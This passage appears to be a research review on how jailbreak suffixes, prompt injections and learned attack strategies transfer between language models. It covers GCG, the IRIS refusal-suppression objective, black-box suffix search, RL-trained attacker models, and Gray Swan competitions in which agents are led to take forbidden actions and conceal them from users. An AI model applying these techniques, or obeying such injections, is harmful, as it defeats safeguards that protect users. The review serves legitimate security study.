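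The study's title can mislead, because "universal" in it refers to models. The experiments support the 2023 paper on universality across requests. Meade and colleagues took triggers optimised on 25 requests and tested them on 25 others and on four collections from different areas, such as hate speech and tax fraud. On models trained by fine-tuning alone, triggers that worked on the first 25 generally worked on the new requests too. For the four such models they examined most closely, the triggers had an even larger effect on the unseen AdvBench requests than on the seen ones, though a clearly smaller effect on one of the other collections. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) renamed the work *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* when they published it in a journal, and described the triggers as "not consistently transferable".

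### Refusing and resisting are different skills

To find out why the preference-optimised models resisted attacks better, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the Llama 2 base model. One was trained on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, another on a general instruction set with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and a third on examples that a base model had generated by following a few written guidelines. All three seemed safe on plain harmful requests, giving harmful answers to 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of them on average, compared with 0% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Starling. But GCG succeeded against all three within its first few steps, while it worked slowly or not at all on the two preference-optimised models.

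The most informative case is the copy of Llama2-7B-Chat, which was trained from the same base model on the chat model's own answers. It therefore refused almost exactly the same requests as the original, but it lacked the original's resistance to optimised suffixes. So a low rate of harmful answers on an ordinary safety test doesn't show how well a model will resist an attack.

It is less certain that preference optimisation itself makes the difference. Meta's chat model also had far more safety training than the three fine-tuned versions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training. Two other models don't fit the pattern, since the triggers failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety, and worked on GPT-3.5, which had preference training.

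### Universal suffixes from a single request

Zou and colleagues had assumed that a universal suffix requires many requests in the objective. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that it doesn't. (This is a different group from the Huang and colleagues whose sampling experiment came up earlier.) They optimised one suffix for each of 50 requests, using one source model at a time, and then tried every suffix on every request. Let $J(q_i, x_j)$ be 1 if the suffix made for request $j$ works on request $i$, and 0 if it fails. They computed three rates from this 50-by-50 grid:

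$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i, x_i) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} J(q_i, x_j) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{unv}} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i, x_j)$$

Huang and colleagues compared three success rates. The first is for each suffix on the request it was optimised for, the second is for a suffix chosen at random, and the third is for the suffix that works on the most requests. They found the first rate to be the lowest, although one would expect it to be the highest. On Llama 2, GCG suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the rates were 2% and 18%.

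Some but not all of that gain must come from choosing the best of 50 suffixes on the same requests used to score it. If every suffix had a true success rate of 34%, the best of 50 would score about 50% on 50 requests by chance, well below 88%. So a few suffixes really are much better than the rest, fewer than 10% of them according to Huang and colleagues.

They offer three reasons why a suffix may fail on its own request and work on others. First, GCG stops far from the best possible suffix, and restarting it from different random seeds gives very different results. Second, some requests yield better suffixes than others, and this difference persisted over ten runs. Third, the affirmative opening may be a bad target that causes the search to get stuck when it attacks a request directly. All three reasons fit the odd 2023 result for Llama 2, where a suffix trained on many requests did better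 than suffixes tailored to individual requests.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the good suffixes switch off refusal in general instead of forcing one particular opening, and they wrote an objective called IRIS that aims at this directly. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}}(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q \Vert s) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r}^\top h)^2$$

Here $h$ runs over the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is small when the prompt causes little activity along $\hat{r}$. On Llama 3, adding the penalty raised the success rate of suffixes on their own requests from 2% to 58%.

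To test transfer, the researchers picked the suffix that worked best on 50 requests and tried it once on each of 50 new ones. Every suffix came from Llama 3, and the target model was not used to produce any of them. The researchers also added the penalty to AutoDAN, which evolves readable attack text from a human-written starting text.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
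| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The new objective clearly improves transfer, since each version with the penalty beats the same version without it on all four target models. But the widely quoted 76% on GPT-4o depends on the human-written starting text. AutoDAN already reaches 56% without the penalty, while the fully automatic version reaches 22% with it. On OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of requests with the penalty and 28% without it. Plain GCG scored 0% there, as none of its 50 suffixes worked on any of the 50 requests.

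Success rates also depended on the source of the new requests. When Huang and colleagues moved from AdvBench to HarmBench, a separate collection with its own judge, the success rate of AutoDAN with IRIS fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4, but hardly fell on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testing on held-out requests from the same list can therefore overstate how universal a suffix is, at least on the more resistant models, although the change of judge may explain part of the drop.

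Plain GCG's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 29% in 2023 to 0% here. This may be partly because OpenAI has since blocked such suffixes, as Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing. But the source model also changed from Vicuna, which is easy to break and was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, to Llama 3, which GCG barely breaks and which had no such tie to the target.

### Searching a closed model directly

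An attacker can also get a universal suffix for a closed model without any transfer, by searching on the target itself. Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, did this using only the model's answers. Their program sends a suffix, has a classifier score how harmful the answer is, and trains a small neural network on the results to predict which suffixes are worth trying next. The universal version maximises the average score over a set of requests $\mathcal{D}$:

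$$S(x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim G(I + x)}\big[f(I, t)\big]$$

where $G$ is the target model, $t$ one of its answers to request $I$ with suffix $x$, and $f$ the classifier's score. The second average is there because the model may answer differently each time. This is the same averaging over inputs as in the earlier trigger searches, but without gradients.

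Jawad and colleagues optimised one suffix per model on 20 requests and tested it on 50 others.

| Target | Seen requests | Unseen requests | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 92% | 4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 44% | 11 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44% | 25% | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 68% | 22 |

The suffixes generalise on every model, but on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo they lose about 20 points on new requests, far more than the 2 to 4 points Zou and colleagues reported. Quoting only the rates on seen requests would badly overstate how universal the suffixes are.

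Both rates use a lenient definition of success, counting a request as broken if the suffix works on at least 20% of repeated tries. The 68% for GPT-4 Turbo could therefore mean that a single try works as little as 14% of the time. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because twenty requests are few and some of the percentages, such as 44% of 20 or 25% of 50, can't come from a single count. With the temperature at zero, the order for GPT-4 Turbo reversed, with 50% on seen requests and 60% on unseen ones.

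These results don't tell us about transfer, because each suffix was made for the model it attacked. They do show that keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't rule out universal suffixes. However, such a search leaves the developer a long record of queries, since Jawad and colleagues typically allowed 25,000 per suffix.

### Results on newer models

GCG still works against newer open-weight models when the attacker has their parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, though they succeeded less often than attacks on smaller models. Success rates were clearly lower when GPT-4o judged the meaning of the answers than when a program checked only how they began. The paper describes transfer between model families as weak in current versions of the method.

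Researchers have kept refining the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists variants that change the target wording, train a second model to generate suffixes, add a term against refusal, or place the optimised tokens elsewhere in the prompt. It proposes running many short searches and continuing the promising ones, instead of running a single long one. That makes sense because GCG runs vary a lot, and Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline late in a long run.

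*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) is the most direct recent test of both universality and transfer. It adapts GCG to indirect prompt injection against agents that handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and team chat. The search optimised text around a fixed malicious instruction, and a program then checked whether the agent had carried it out.

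On an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time. Injections optimised over many tasks did at least as well as those made for one task, and they still worked on new tasks and in new areas. This matches the pattern in the jailbreak studies, though the kind of attack is different. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the agent's prompt already contains most of what a specific attack needs, such as the names of the tools and how to call them, so the injected text only has to redirect the model, and much the same redirection can work for many tasks.

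Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, the only frontier model among their three main targets. This agrees with the transfer rates of 0% to 2% that Huang and colleagues measured for plain GCG jailbreaks on three GPT-4 models. However, it doesn't show how often a GCG jailbreak would transfer, since an injection may not have to get past refusal training.

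The 2023 claim about universality therefore still holds. When GCG finds a suffix that breaks a model on a couple of dozen requests, the suffix will usually work on many others, though a test on requests from the same list may exaggerate how many. The claim about transfer was true of some closed models in 2023, above all GPT-3.5, but the evidence no longer supports it for the original method on leading closed models. IRIS shows that a better objective can recover some of the lost transfer, at least on models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers of closed models now have less reason to worry about a gradient search on a small open-weight model than the 2023 figures suggested, but anyone who deploys an open-weight model has to assume that an attacker can run the search on that model directly.

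Attackers may do better without gradients. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues achieved a 45.2% success rate, nearly twice GCG's, with TAP, which doesn't use the target's parameters. In TAP, a second language model writes attacks in ordinary language and revises them based on the target's responses. Run directly against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time.

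## Experiments with attack strategies in ordinary language

TAP starts from scratch on every model, so its success on two models doesn't show that anything carried over from one to the other. To test for transfer, researchers let an attacker learn on a source model, freeze what it has learned, and run it on a target model that wasn't used in the learning. As a baseline, they run the same attacker on the target without the learned part. The frozen part may be a principle written in English, a small network that selects tactics, or the parameters of a language model trained to attack.

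In these experiments, the attacker writes a new text for each request, and in a conversation it also reacts to the target's answers. The experiments therefore test the transfer of strategies rather than of fixed strings.

Let $R_T(A)$ be the success rate of attacker $A$ on target $T$. With $A_0$ for the attacker without the learned part, $A_S$ for the attacker that learned on source $S$, and $A_T$ for one that learned on the target itself, the share of the benefit that carries over is

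$$K_{S \to T} = \frac{R_T(A_S) - R_T(A_0)}{R_T(A_T) - R_T(A_0)}$$

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds 20% of the time on the target, one trained on the source 50%, and one trained on the target 80%. Training on the source adds 30 points and training on the target adds 60, so half of the benefit carried over. Dividing 50 by 80 would give 63%, because it counts successes the attacker would have had without training.

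### Restyled requests on 31 models

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that models share a weakness to one kind of attack, and it does so without a source model. The benchmark takes harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and uses the model DeepSeek V3.2 to rewrite them in five literary and scholarly styles. Each rewrite keeps the harmful aim but presents it as a task of interpretation. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewrites 55.75%. Success rates by style ranged from 36.8% for stream of consciousness to 64.7% for a style modelled on scholastic theology.

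Nobody tuned the rewrites to the models under test, so many models must share some weakness to this kind of disguise, though to very different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave harmful answers to 9.2% of the rewrites, GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 73.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 81.0%. How well the disguise worked across subjects also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to none of the rewrites about weapons of mass destruction but to 26.3% of those about privacy and intellectual property. Mistral Large gave harmful answers to 90.5% of the rewrites about weapons of mass destruction.

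The judging method makes the exact figures uncertain. Three open-weight models voted on each answer and were instructed to mark doubtful ones as unsafe. All three were also among the 31 targets, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had written the rewrites. The judges were given the answer but not the request, so the vote couldn't reflect whether the answer served the original aim. This method probably inflates the rate for the rewrites more than the rate for the originals. Models plainly refuse most of the original requests, and a refusal is easy to judge, while a rewrite can produce a long interpretation that is only arguably harmful. Still, overcounting unsafe answers seems unlikely to account for a gap of 52 points.

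### Easy and hard targets

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, froze a very small part of the attacker. They started from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 jailbreak tactics. On each trial, a network with about 2,200 parameters scored 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic and selected one. The language model Mixtral then wrote an attack from that pair, and the judge's verdict on the target's answer updated the network.

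The researchers trained this selector for 10,000 trials on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-70B, then ran it without further training on the other model. The baseline picks pairs at random. These are the results for the version of the selector that concentrates most on what has worked before:

| Target | Random pairs | Selector trained on the other model | Selector trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
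| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

The selector trained on Llama-3 kept 96% of its benefit when used on Mistral, while the one trained on Mistral kept 46% on Llama-3. Both percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the last column averages over all of training, including early trials before the selector had learned much. This averaging may also explain why a more exploratory selector did better on Llama-3 after training on Mistral (18.4%) than during training on Llama-3 itself (15.5%).

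A more serious problem with reading these figures as the transfer of a strategy is that the selector chooses the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by choosing subjects on which both models are poorly guarded. Zymet and colleagues found that this version of the selector narrowed its range of requests as it learned but hardly narrowed its range of tactics. They suspect that the targets are guarded against certain kinds of request but not certain kinds of tactic. Much of what carried over may therefore be knowledge of which subjects to ask about.

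He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, avoided this problem by giving every attacker the same requests. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to attack over conversations of up to five turns. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward every turn of a successful conversation equally. Their method, TRACE, instead deletes one turn at a time and has the target answer the final message again. A turn gets more credit if deleting it makes the answer less harmful.

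They trained on requests from AdvBench and tested on 159 from HarmBench, with one conversation counting as one try:

| Attacker trained on | Success on Qwen2.5-7B | Success on gpt-oss-20b | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target (untrained) | 44.9% | 22.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 82.4% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 49.9% | 80.1% |
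| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

Every trained attacker beat the untrained one on every target, so some of the benefit of training carried over in all six transfers between single models. As with the selectors, the amount depended on the direction of transfer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the easiest of the three targets, attackers trained on other models did about as well as the one trained on it. On the two harder targets, transferred attackers kept between 34% and 58% of the benefit. An attacker trained on an easy target will therefore probably lose much of the benefit when used against a harder one.

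### Training on several targets

The last row of the table shows the results for an attacker trained on two models together. On each of those models, it beat the attacker trained on that model alone, by 1 and 4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, which it was not trained on, it beat the same two attackers by 1 and 5 points.

These gains are much smaller than they appear from the paper's averages. Across three collections of requests, He and colleagues report an average transfer rate of 89.6% for the jointly trained attacker and 42.1% for the one trained on Qwen. But the average for the jointly trained attacker comes from attacks on Qwen, the easy target, while the other comes from attacks on the two hard targets.

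Results on closed models are better evidence. The jointly trained attacker succeeded on 79.7% of single tries against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker trained on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model also developed by Google, reached 68.8% on Flash and 70.2% on Pro. Training on two unrelated models worked better than training on one model from the target's developer, but the comparison can't show whether this was because there were two models or because of which two were chosen. The paper's headline rates for closed models are higher, at 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they count a request as a success if any of five conversations succeeds, and they come from a different judge.

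The measured benefit of joint training also depends on the judge. HarmBench's classifier both rewarded the attackers during training and scored them afterwards, so they may have overfitted to it. Under that classifier, the jointly trained attacker averaged 87.1% over the three open-weight models and three collections of requests, while attackers trained separately on each target averaged 85.0%. When GPT-4o was the judge, the jointly trained attacker fell behind, with 77.7% against 80.7%. Training on several targets probably helps with unfamiliar models, but the evidence so far comes from one pair of training models.

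### Models that don't share the weakness

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker that has no tools and must talk an agent into using its tools for a forbidden purpose. The agent's tools include functions such as sending email or making payments. A program checked whether the attack had succeeded. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained against an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B. It converged on short messages that read like commands and made little use of persuasion. It did nearly as well when limited to a single message as it did with three turns.

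They then ran the single-message attacker against other models, using 41 tasks the attacker hadn't trained on and 100 tries per task. The two baselines used the attacker model before training, one with a neutral prompt that stated only the goal and the rules, and the other with instructions to be deceptive and strategic.

| Target | Untrained, neutral prompt | Untrained, adversarial prompt | Trained attacker |
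|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (source) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

How impressive the transfers look depends on the neutral baseline. The researchers picked tasks that their Qwen agent almost always refused, but other models refused them less. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the forbidden action in 40.7% of tries with the neutral prompt, so training added only 15 percentage points there, compared with 32 on DeepSeek V3.1. Using the adversarial prompt as the baseline would overstate the gains for both models, since it produced the forbidden action less often than the neutral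 prompt did.

On three models, the trained attacker did worse than an untrained one. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30.1% of the trained attacker's attempts, compared with 19.2% for the untrained attacker with the adversarial prompt. GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of the trained attacker's attempts, a higher rate than for either baseline. Perhaps bare commands of this kind trigger refusals in these models. The attack worked much better on DeepSeek and Gemini than on two other sizes of Qwen2.5, so model family was a poor predictor of success. Nellessen and Kachman suspect that models share such weaknesses when their safety training has methods or data in common, but their experiment doesn't test this.

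A model that resists one transferred strategy may still be vulnerable to another. The command-like messages almost never worked on Llama 4 Maverick, but it gave harmful answers to 63.6% of the restyled requests in the benchmark of Galisai and colleagues. Although the tasks and judges differ too much to compare the two rates closely, the gap is too large to call the model robust from the first result alone.

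### Principles learned on Claude and tried on Gemini

An attack strategy written as advice in ordinary language is the most readable thing to carry from one model to another. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The attacker plants a comment in a forum thread that the agent reads while doing a job for its user. An attack succeeds only if the agent both carries out the attacker's goal, such as deleting a file, and finishes the user's job. A program checks both by inspecting the state of the machine.

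The language model Grok 4.3 writes the comments. It starts from 11 general principles, which the researchers based in part on strategies that human competitors had found. When an attack fails, Grok examines what the agent did and the reasons it gave, then proposes a new principle that might get around the obstacle, which goes into a library for later attacks. Each round of feedback from the Claude models costs 150 to 250 dollars, so an attacker would save money if principles learned on one model also worked on others.

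To test this, the researchers took two principles learned on Claude Opus 4.6, one about making a planted comment credible and the other about wording its harmful step. They added each separately to the original 11 and attacked two other models, with up to ten tries for each of 50 cases.

| Target | Original principles | With the first added | With the second added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 16% | 14% |
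| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 18% | 12% |

All four changes are improvements, but they rest on very few cases. The largest, from 8% to 18%, is an increase from four successes to nine. Even if the attacker used the principle to succeed on five new cases and lost none of the old ones, an exact test on the paired cases would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other three changes amount to two or three cases each. Xiong and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. When the attacker could learn from failures on the target itself, it reached 24% on Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini, though it then had many new principles to draw on.

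The evidence that the principles work on new tasks is stronger. The researchers froze the whole library and gave the attacker one try at each of 50 cases built around one new job for the user, installing a software package. The success rate rose from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. The result may not extend to other kinds of work or other places to hide an attack, because every case involved that same job and the attacker again planted its text in a forum comment.

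### Whether the strategy stays the same

When an attacker model rewrites every prompt, the claim that "the same strategy works on both models" can be too imprecise. How imprecise it is depends on what the attacker could see and what the researchers held fixed.

The agent-to-agent study comes closest to a strict test. Its single-message attacker writes before the target has produced any output and has no information about which model the target is. It therefore draws its messages for a given task from the same distribution whatever the target, and the messages share a recognisable style. If it succeeds on DeepSeek and fails on Llama 4, the difference must come from the targets.

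The selectors of Zymet and colleagues also work without seeing the target's answers, but they carry over a set of preferences among thousands of tactics and requests. The selector trained and run on Mistral-7B used 4,068 different tactics in its successful attacks, which can hardly be called one strategy. Its success may also owe more to the choice of requests than to the tactics.

Transfer between models is weaker still as evidence of a shared weakness when the attacker is conversational, because it can adapt to the target. He et al. found that successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had to begin more cautiously than those on Qwen2.5-7B. A frozen attacker could be cautious with the first and direct with the second. Success on both would show that it had become a better attacker in general, but not that the two models share a particular weakness.

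The written principles are at least explicit. Grok writes the comments both with and without the new principle, so the baseline controls for its skill. But each comment also draws on several older principles, and some of the gain might come from giving Grok extra advice of any kind. Adding an irrelevant principle of the same length would test for that.

Even the loose claim should worry developers, because an attacker who has practised on one model often has an advantage on the next. Explaining why models fail together requires the stricter claim. One useful experiment would send the target model both the exact texts that worked on the source model and new texts written with the same strategy. If the old texts worked as well as the new ones, the result would be evidence that the texts themselves transfer.

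## Public red-teaming competitions

In public red-teaming competitions, hundreds of people write attacks by hand, and the organisers later test the successful ones, unchanged, on other models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two such competitions targeting AI agents, together with government institutes and model developers. In both, some attacks worked on each model, and attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked well on the others. The organisers of the 2026 competition suggest that the models share a basic weakness in how they follow instructions. Their data are consistent with this, but several features of a competition could produce much of the same pattern even if the models shared no such weakness.

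### The Agent Red Teaming challenge of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, and awarded $171,800 in prizes. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and the attacker had to bring about a specified outcome. In one, a pharmaceutical sales agent was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin, and the attacker had to make it knowingly sell 1,250 vials at $350 each.

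In some scenarios the attacker talked to the agent directly. In others he could only write a piece of text that the agent would come across in its work, such as part of a CV. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these average success rates:

| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
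| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Pursuing a forbidden objective | 7.0% | none |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The overall average success rate is 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The averages probably give each model or scenario equal weight, regardless of how many attempts it received. Indirect attacks succeeded at almost five times the rate of direct ones, but the two types were tested in different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

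Programs judged some scenarios by checking which tools the agent had used. For others, three language models voted. A participant who disagreed with a verdict could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK AI Security Institute. The automated judges still made mistakes that favoured the attackers. One participant had to make an agent speak French against its rules, and got it to repeat a single word that looks the same in English. Another told the insulin agent that the vials were ten times as concentrated as usual, so the price was legal according to the information the agent had.

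The organisers then applied a stricter judge, kept up to five attacks for each pair of model and scenario (4,700 in all), and ran them on 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all of them after ten.

The result is some evidence that attacks transfer between models. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so no participant could have tailored an attack to them, and they failed like the rest. The result is not evidence of a universal attack, because each scenario had its own set of about 107 attacks.

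### The 2026 competition and its hidden attacks

Gray Swan's next competition for agents allowed only indirect attacks and tested whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). An attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, as a new condition, keep the user from finding out. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. A comment planted among the existing reviews has to make the assistant post a one-star review instead and then report that the five-star review is online.

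The competition drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models; 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email or a calendar, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen. Four scenarios were a pilot, so the main results cover the other 37. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B (which was trained specially to resist injections) faced only 29 because they can't read images.

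Attackers had more information than they would in practice, because they saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they could plant only one text and couldn't build up an attack in several steps. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks of this kind, and warn against treating them as a measure of how secure real products are.

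Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Success rates were 4.8% for tool-use agents, 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and they suspect that models resisted attacks better there because the material resembled the models' safety training.

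The requirement that the attack be hidden makes the difference between Gemini and Opus look larger than it is. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message also satisfied the judge in 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus's final message satisfied the judge in only 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the action. Dividing Opus's 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore failed 17 times as often as Opus by the competition's measure, but only about eight times as often if we count harmful actions alone. The second comparison may matter more to a user whose money was sent to a stranger.

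Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed the competition and commented on the design and the paper. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not have spared Claude on purpose. The number of people who attacked a model was also not systematically related to how often the model failed.

### Why attacks on robust models transfer better

In both competitions, attacks that worked on a robust model were more likely to work on other models. In 2025, attacks on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred especially well, and models such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. The mix of source models is very unlikely to have distorted the 2025 results, because nearly every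 model contributed its full share of attacks. Five attacks for each pairing of the 22 models and 44 scenarios would make 4,840, and the collection holds 4,700.

In the 2026 transfer test, which covered 15 models, most of the 2,679 attacks came from the less robust ones, so the rows of the matrix are more informative than its totals:

| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
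|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

The range of 44% to 81% comes from only 44 attacks, so each figure in it has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points. Chance also tends to widen the range, because its ends are the lowest and highest of 14 uncertain figures. The margins are wider for models that can't read images, since the organisers couldn't run every attack on them. The 0% for Qwen's attacks is much more certain. Even if one of the 276 attacks had succeeded and the rate had been rounded down to 0%, the true rate would probably be below 2%.

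Across the whole collection, 2.5% of attacks, or about 67, worked on Opus. At least half of the 44 attacks originally found on Opus worked again, so they account for at least 22 of the 67. At most 1.7% of the attacks found on other models therefore worked on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, and that robust and vulnerable models fail in different ways. An invented example shows that the asymmetry doesn't require any difference in kind. Suppose participants send 1,000 texts to a weak model and to a strong one:

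| Quality of text | Number | Success on weak model | Success on strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| Fair | 150 | 50% | 0% |
| Useless | 840 | 0% | 0% |

On average, 82 attempts (8.2%) succeed on the weak model and 5 (0.5%) on the strong one, similar to the rates for Gemini and Opus. Only excellent texts succeed on the strong model, so those 5 also work on the weak model 70% of the time. The 82 successes on the weak model are mostly fair texts, and only about 4% of the 82 work on the strong model.

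The example still assumes that a text that works very well against one model also works very well against the other. If different models' weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that broke Opus should do no better against other models than an ordinary attempt, and ordinary attempts succeeded at most 8.5% of the time against any model in the competition. Success rates of 44% and more are far higher. The models' weaknesses therefore seem to be related, but the competition itself could explain part of the difference in three ways.

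Some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The 44 attacks on Opus come from the 13 scenarios in which anyone broke it, and the organisers reran each attack only in its own scenario. If every model is easy to break in those 13, the attacks will do well against all of them, whatever the attacks' quality. The attacks on Qwen may include many from the other 24 scenarios, where nobody broke Opus. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same 13 scenarios would remove the effect of scenario difficulty.

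Participants also tried their successful attacks on other models, which can inflate the apparent transfer. The organisers saw signs of this when successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply as participants discovered templates that worked widely. With a log of the model on which a participant first tried each attack, researchers could count only transfers to models that participant had not yet tried.

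Finally, the attacks on Opus may come from better attackers. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, and beating the hardest model takes skill. A skilled person may write texts that are clear, fit the scenario and tell the agent convincingly what to report to its user. These qualities would help against any model. Comparing each person's texts that succeeded on Opus with their texts that succeeded only on weaker models could help separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the target.

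Results on models outside the competition avoid the problem of reuse, because nobody could have practised on those models. Of all the attacks in the 2026 collection, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 35% on Kimi K2 without reasoning. These rates combine attacks from all sources, and both models are closely related to some of the 13 in the competition, but they are the best evidence from this competition that finished attacks carry over to a new model.

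### How the organisers found universal attacks

To look for attacks that worked in different scenarios, the organisers grouped successful texts by similarity. They used a small language model to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two texts with embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

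It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. The organisers linked every two attacks with a similarity above 0.8. A cluster is a set of attacks in which one can get from any member to any other by following links, which mathematicians call a connected component. They kept the clusters that covered at least three scenarios, and found five:

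| What the texts have in common | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Average similarity | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
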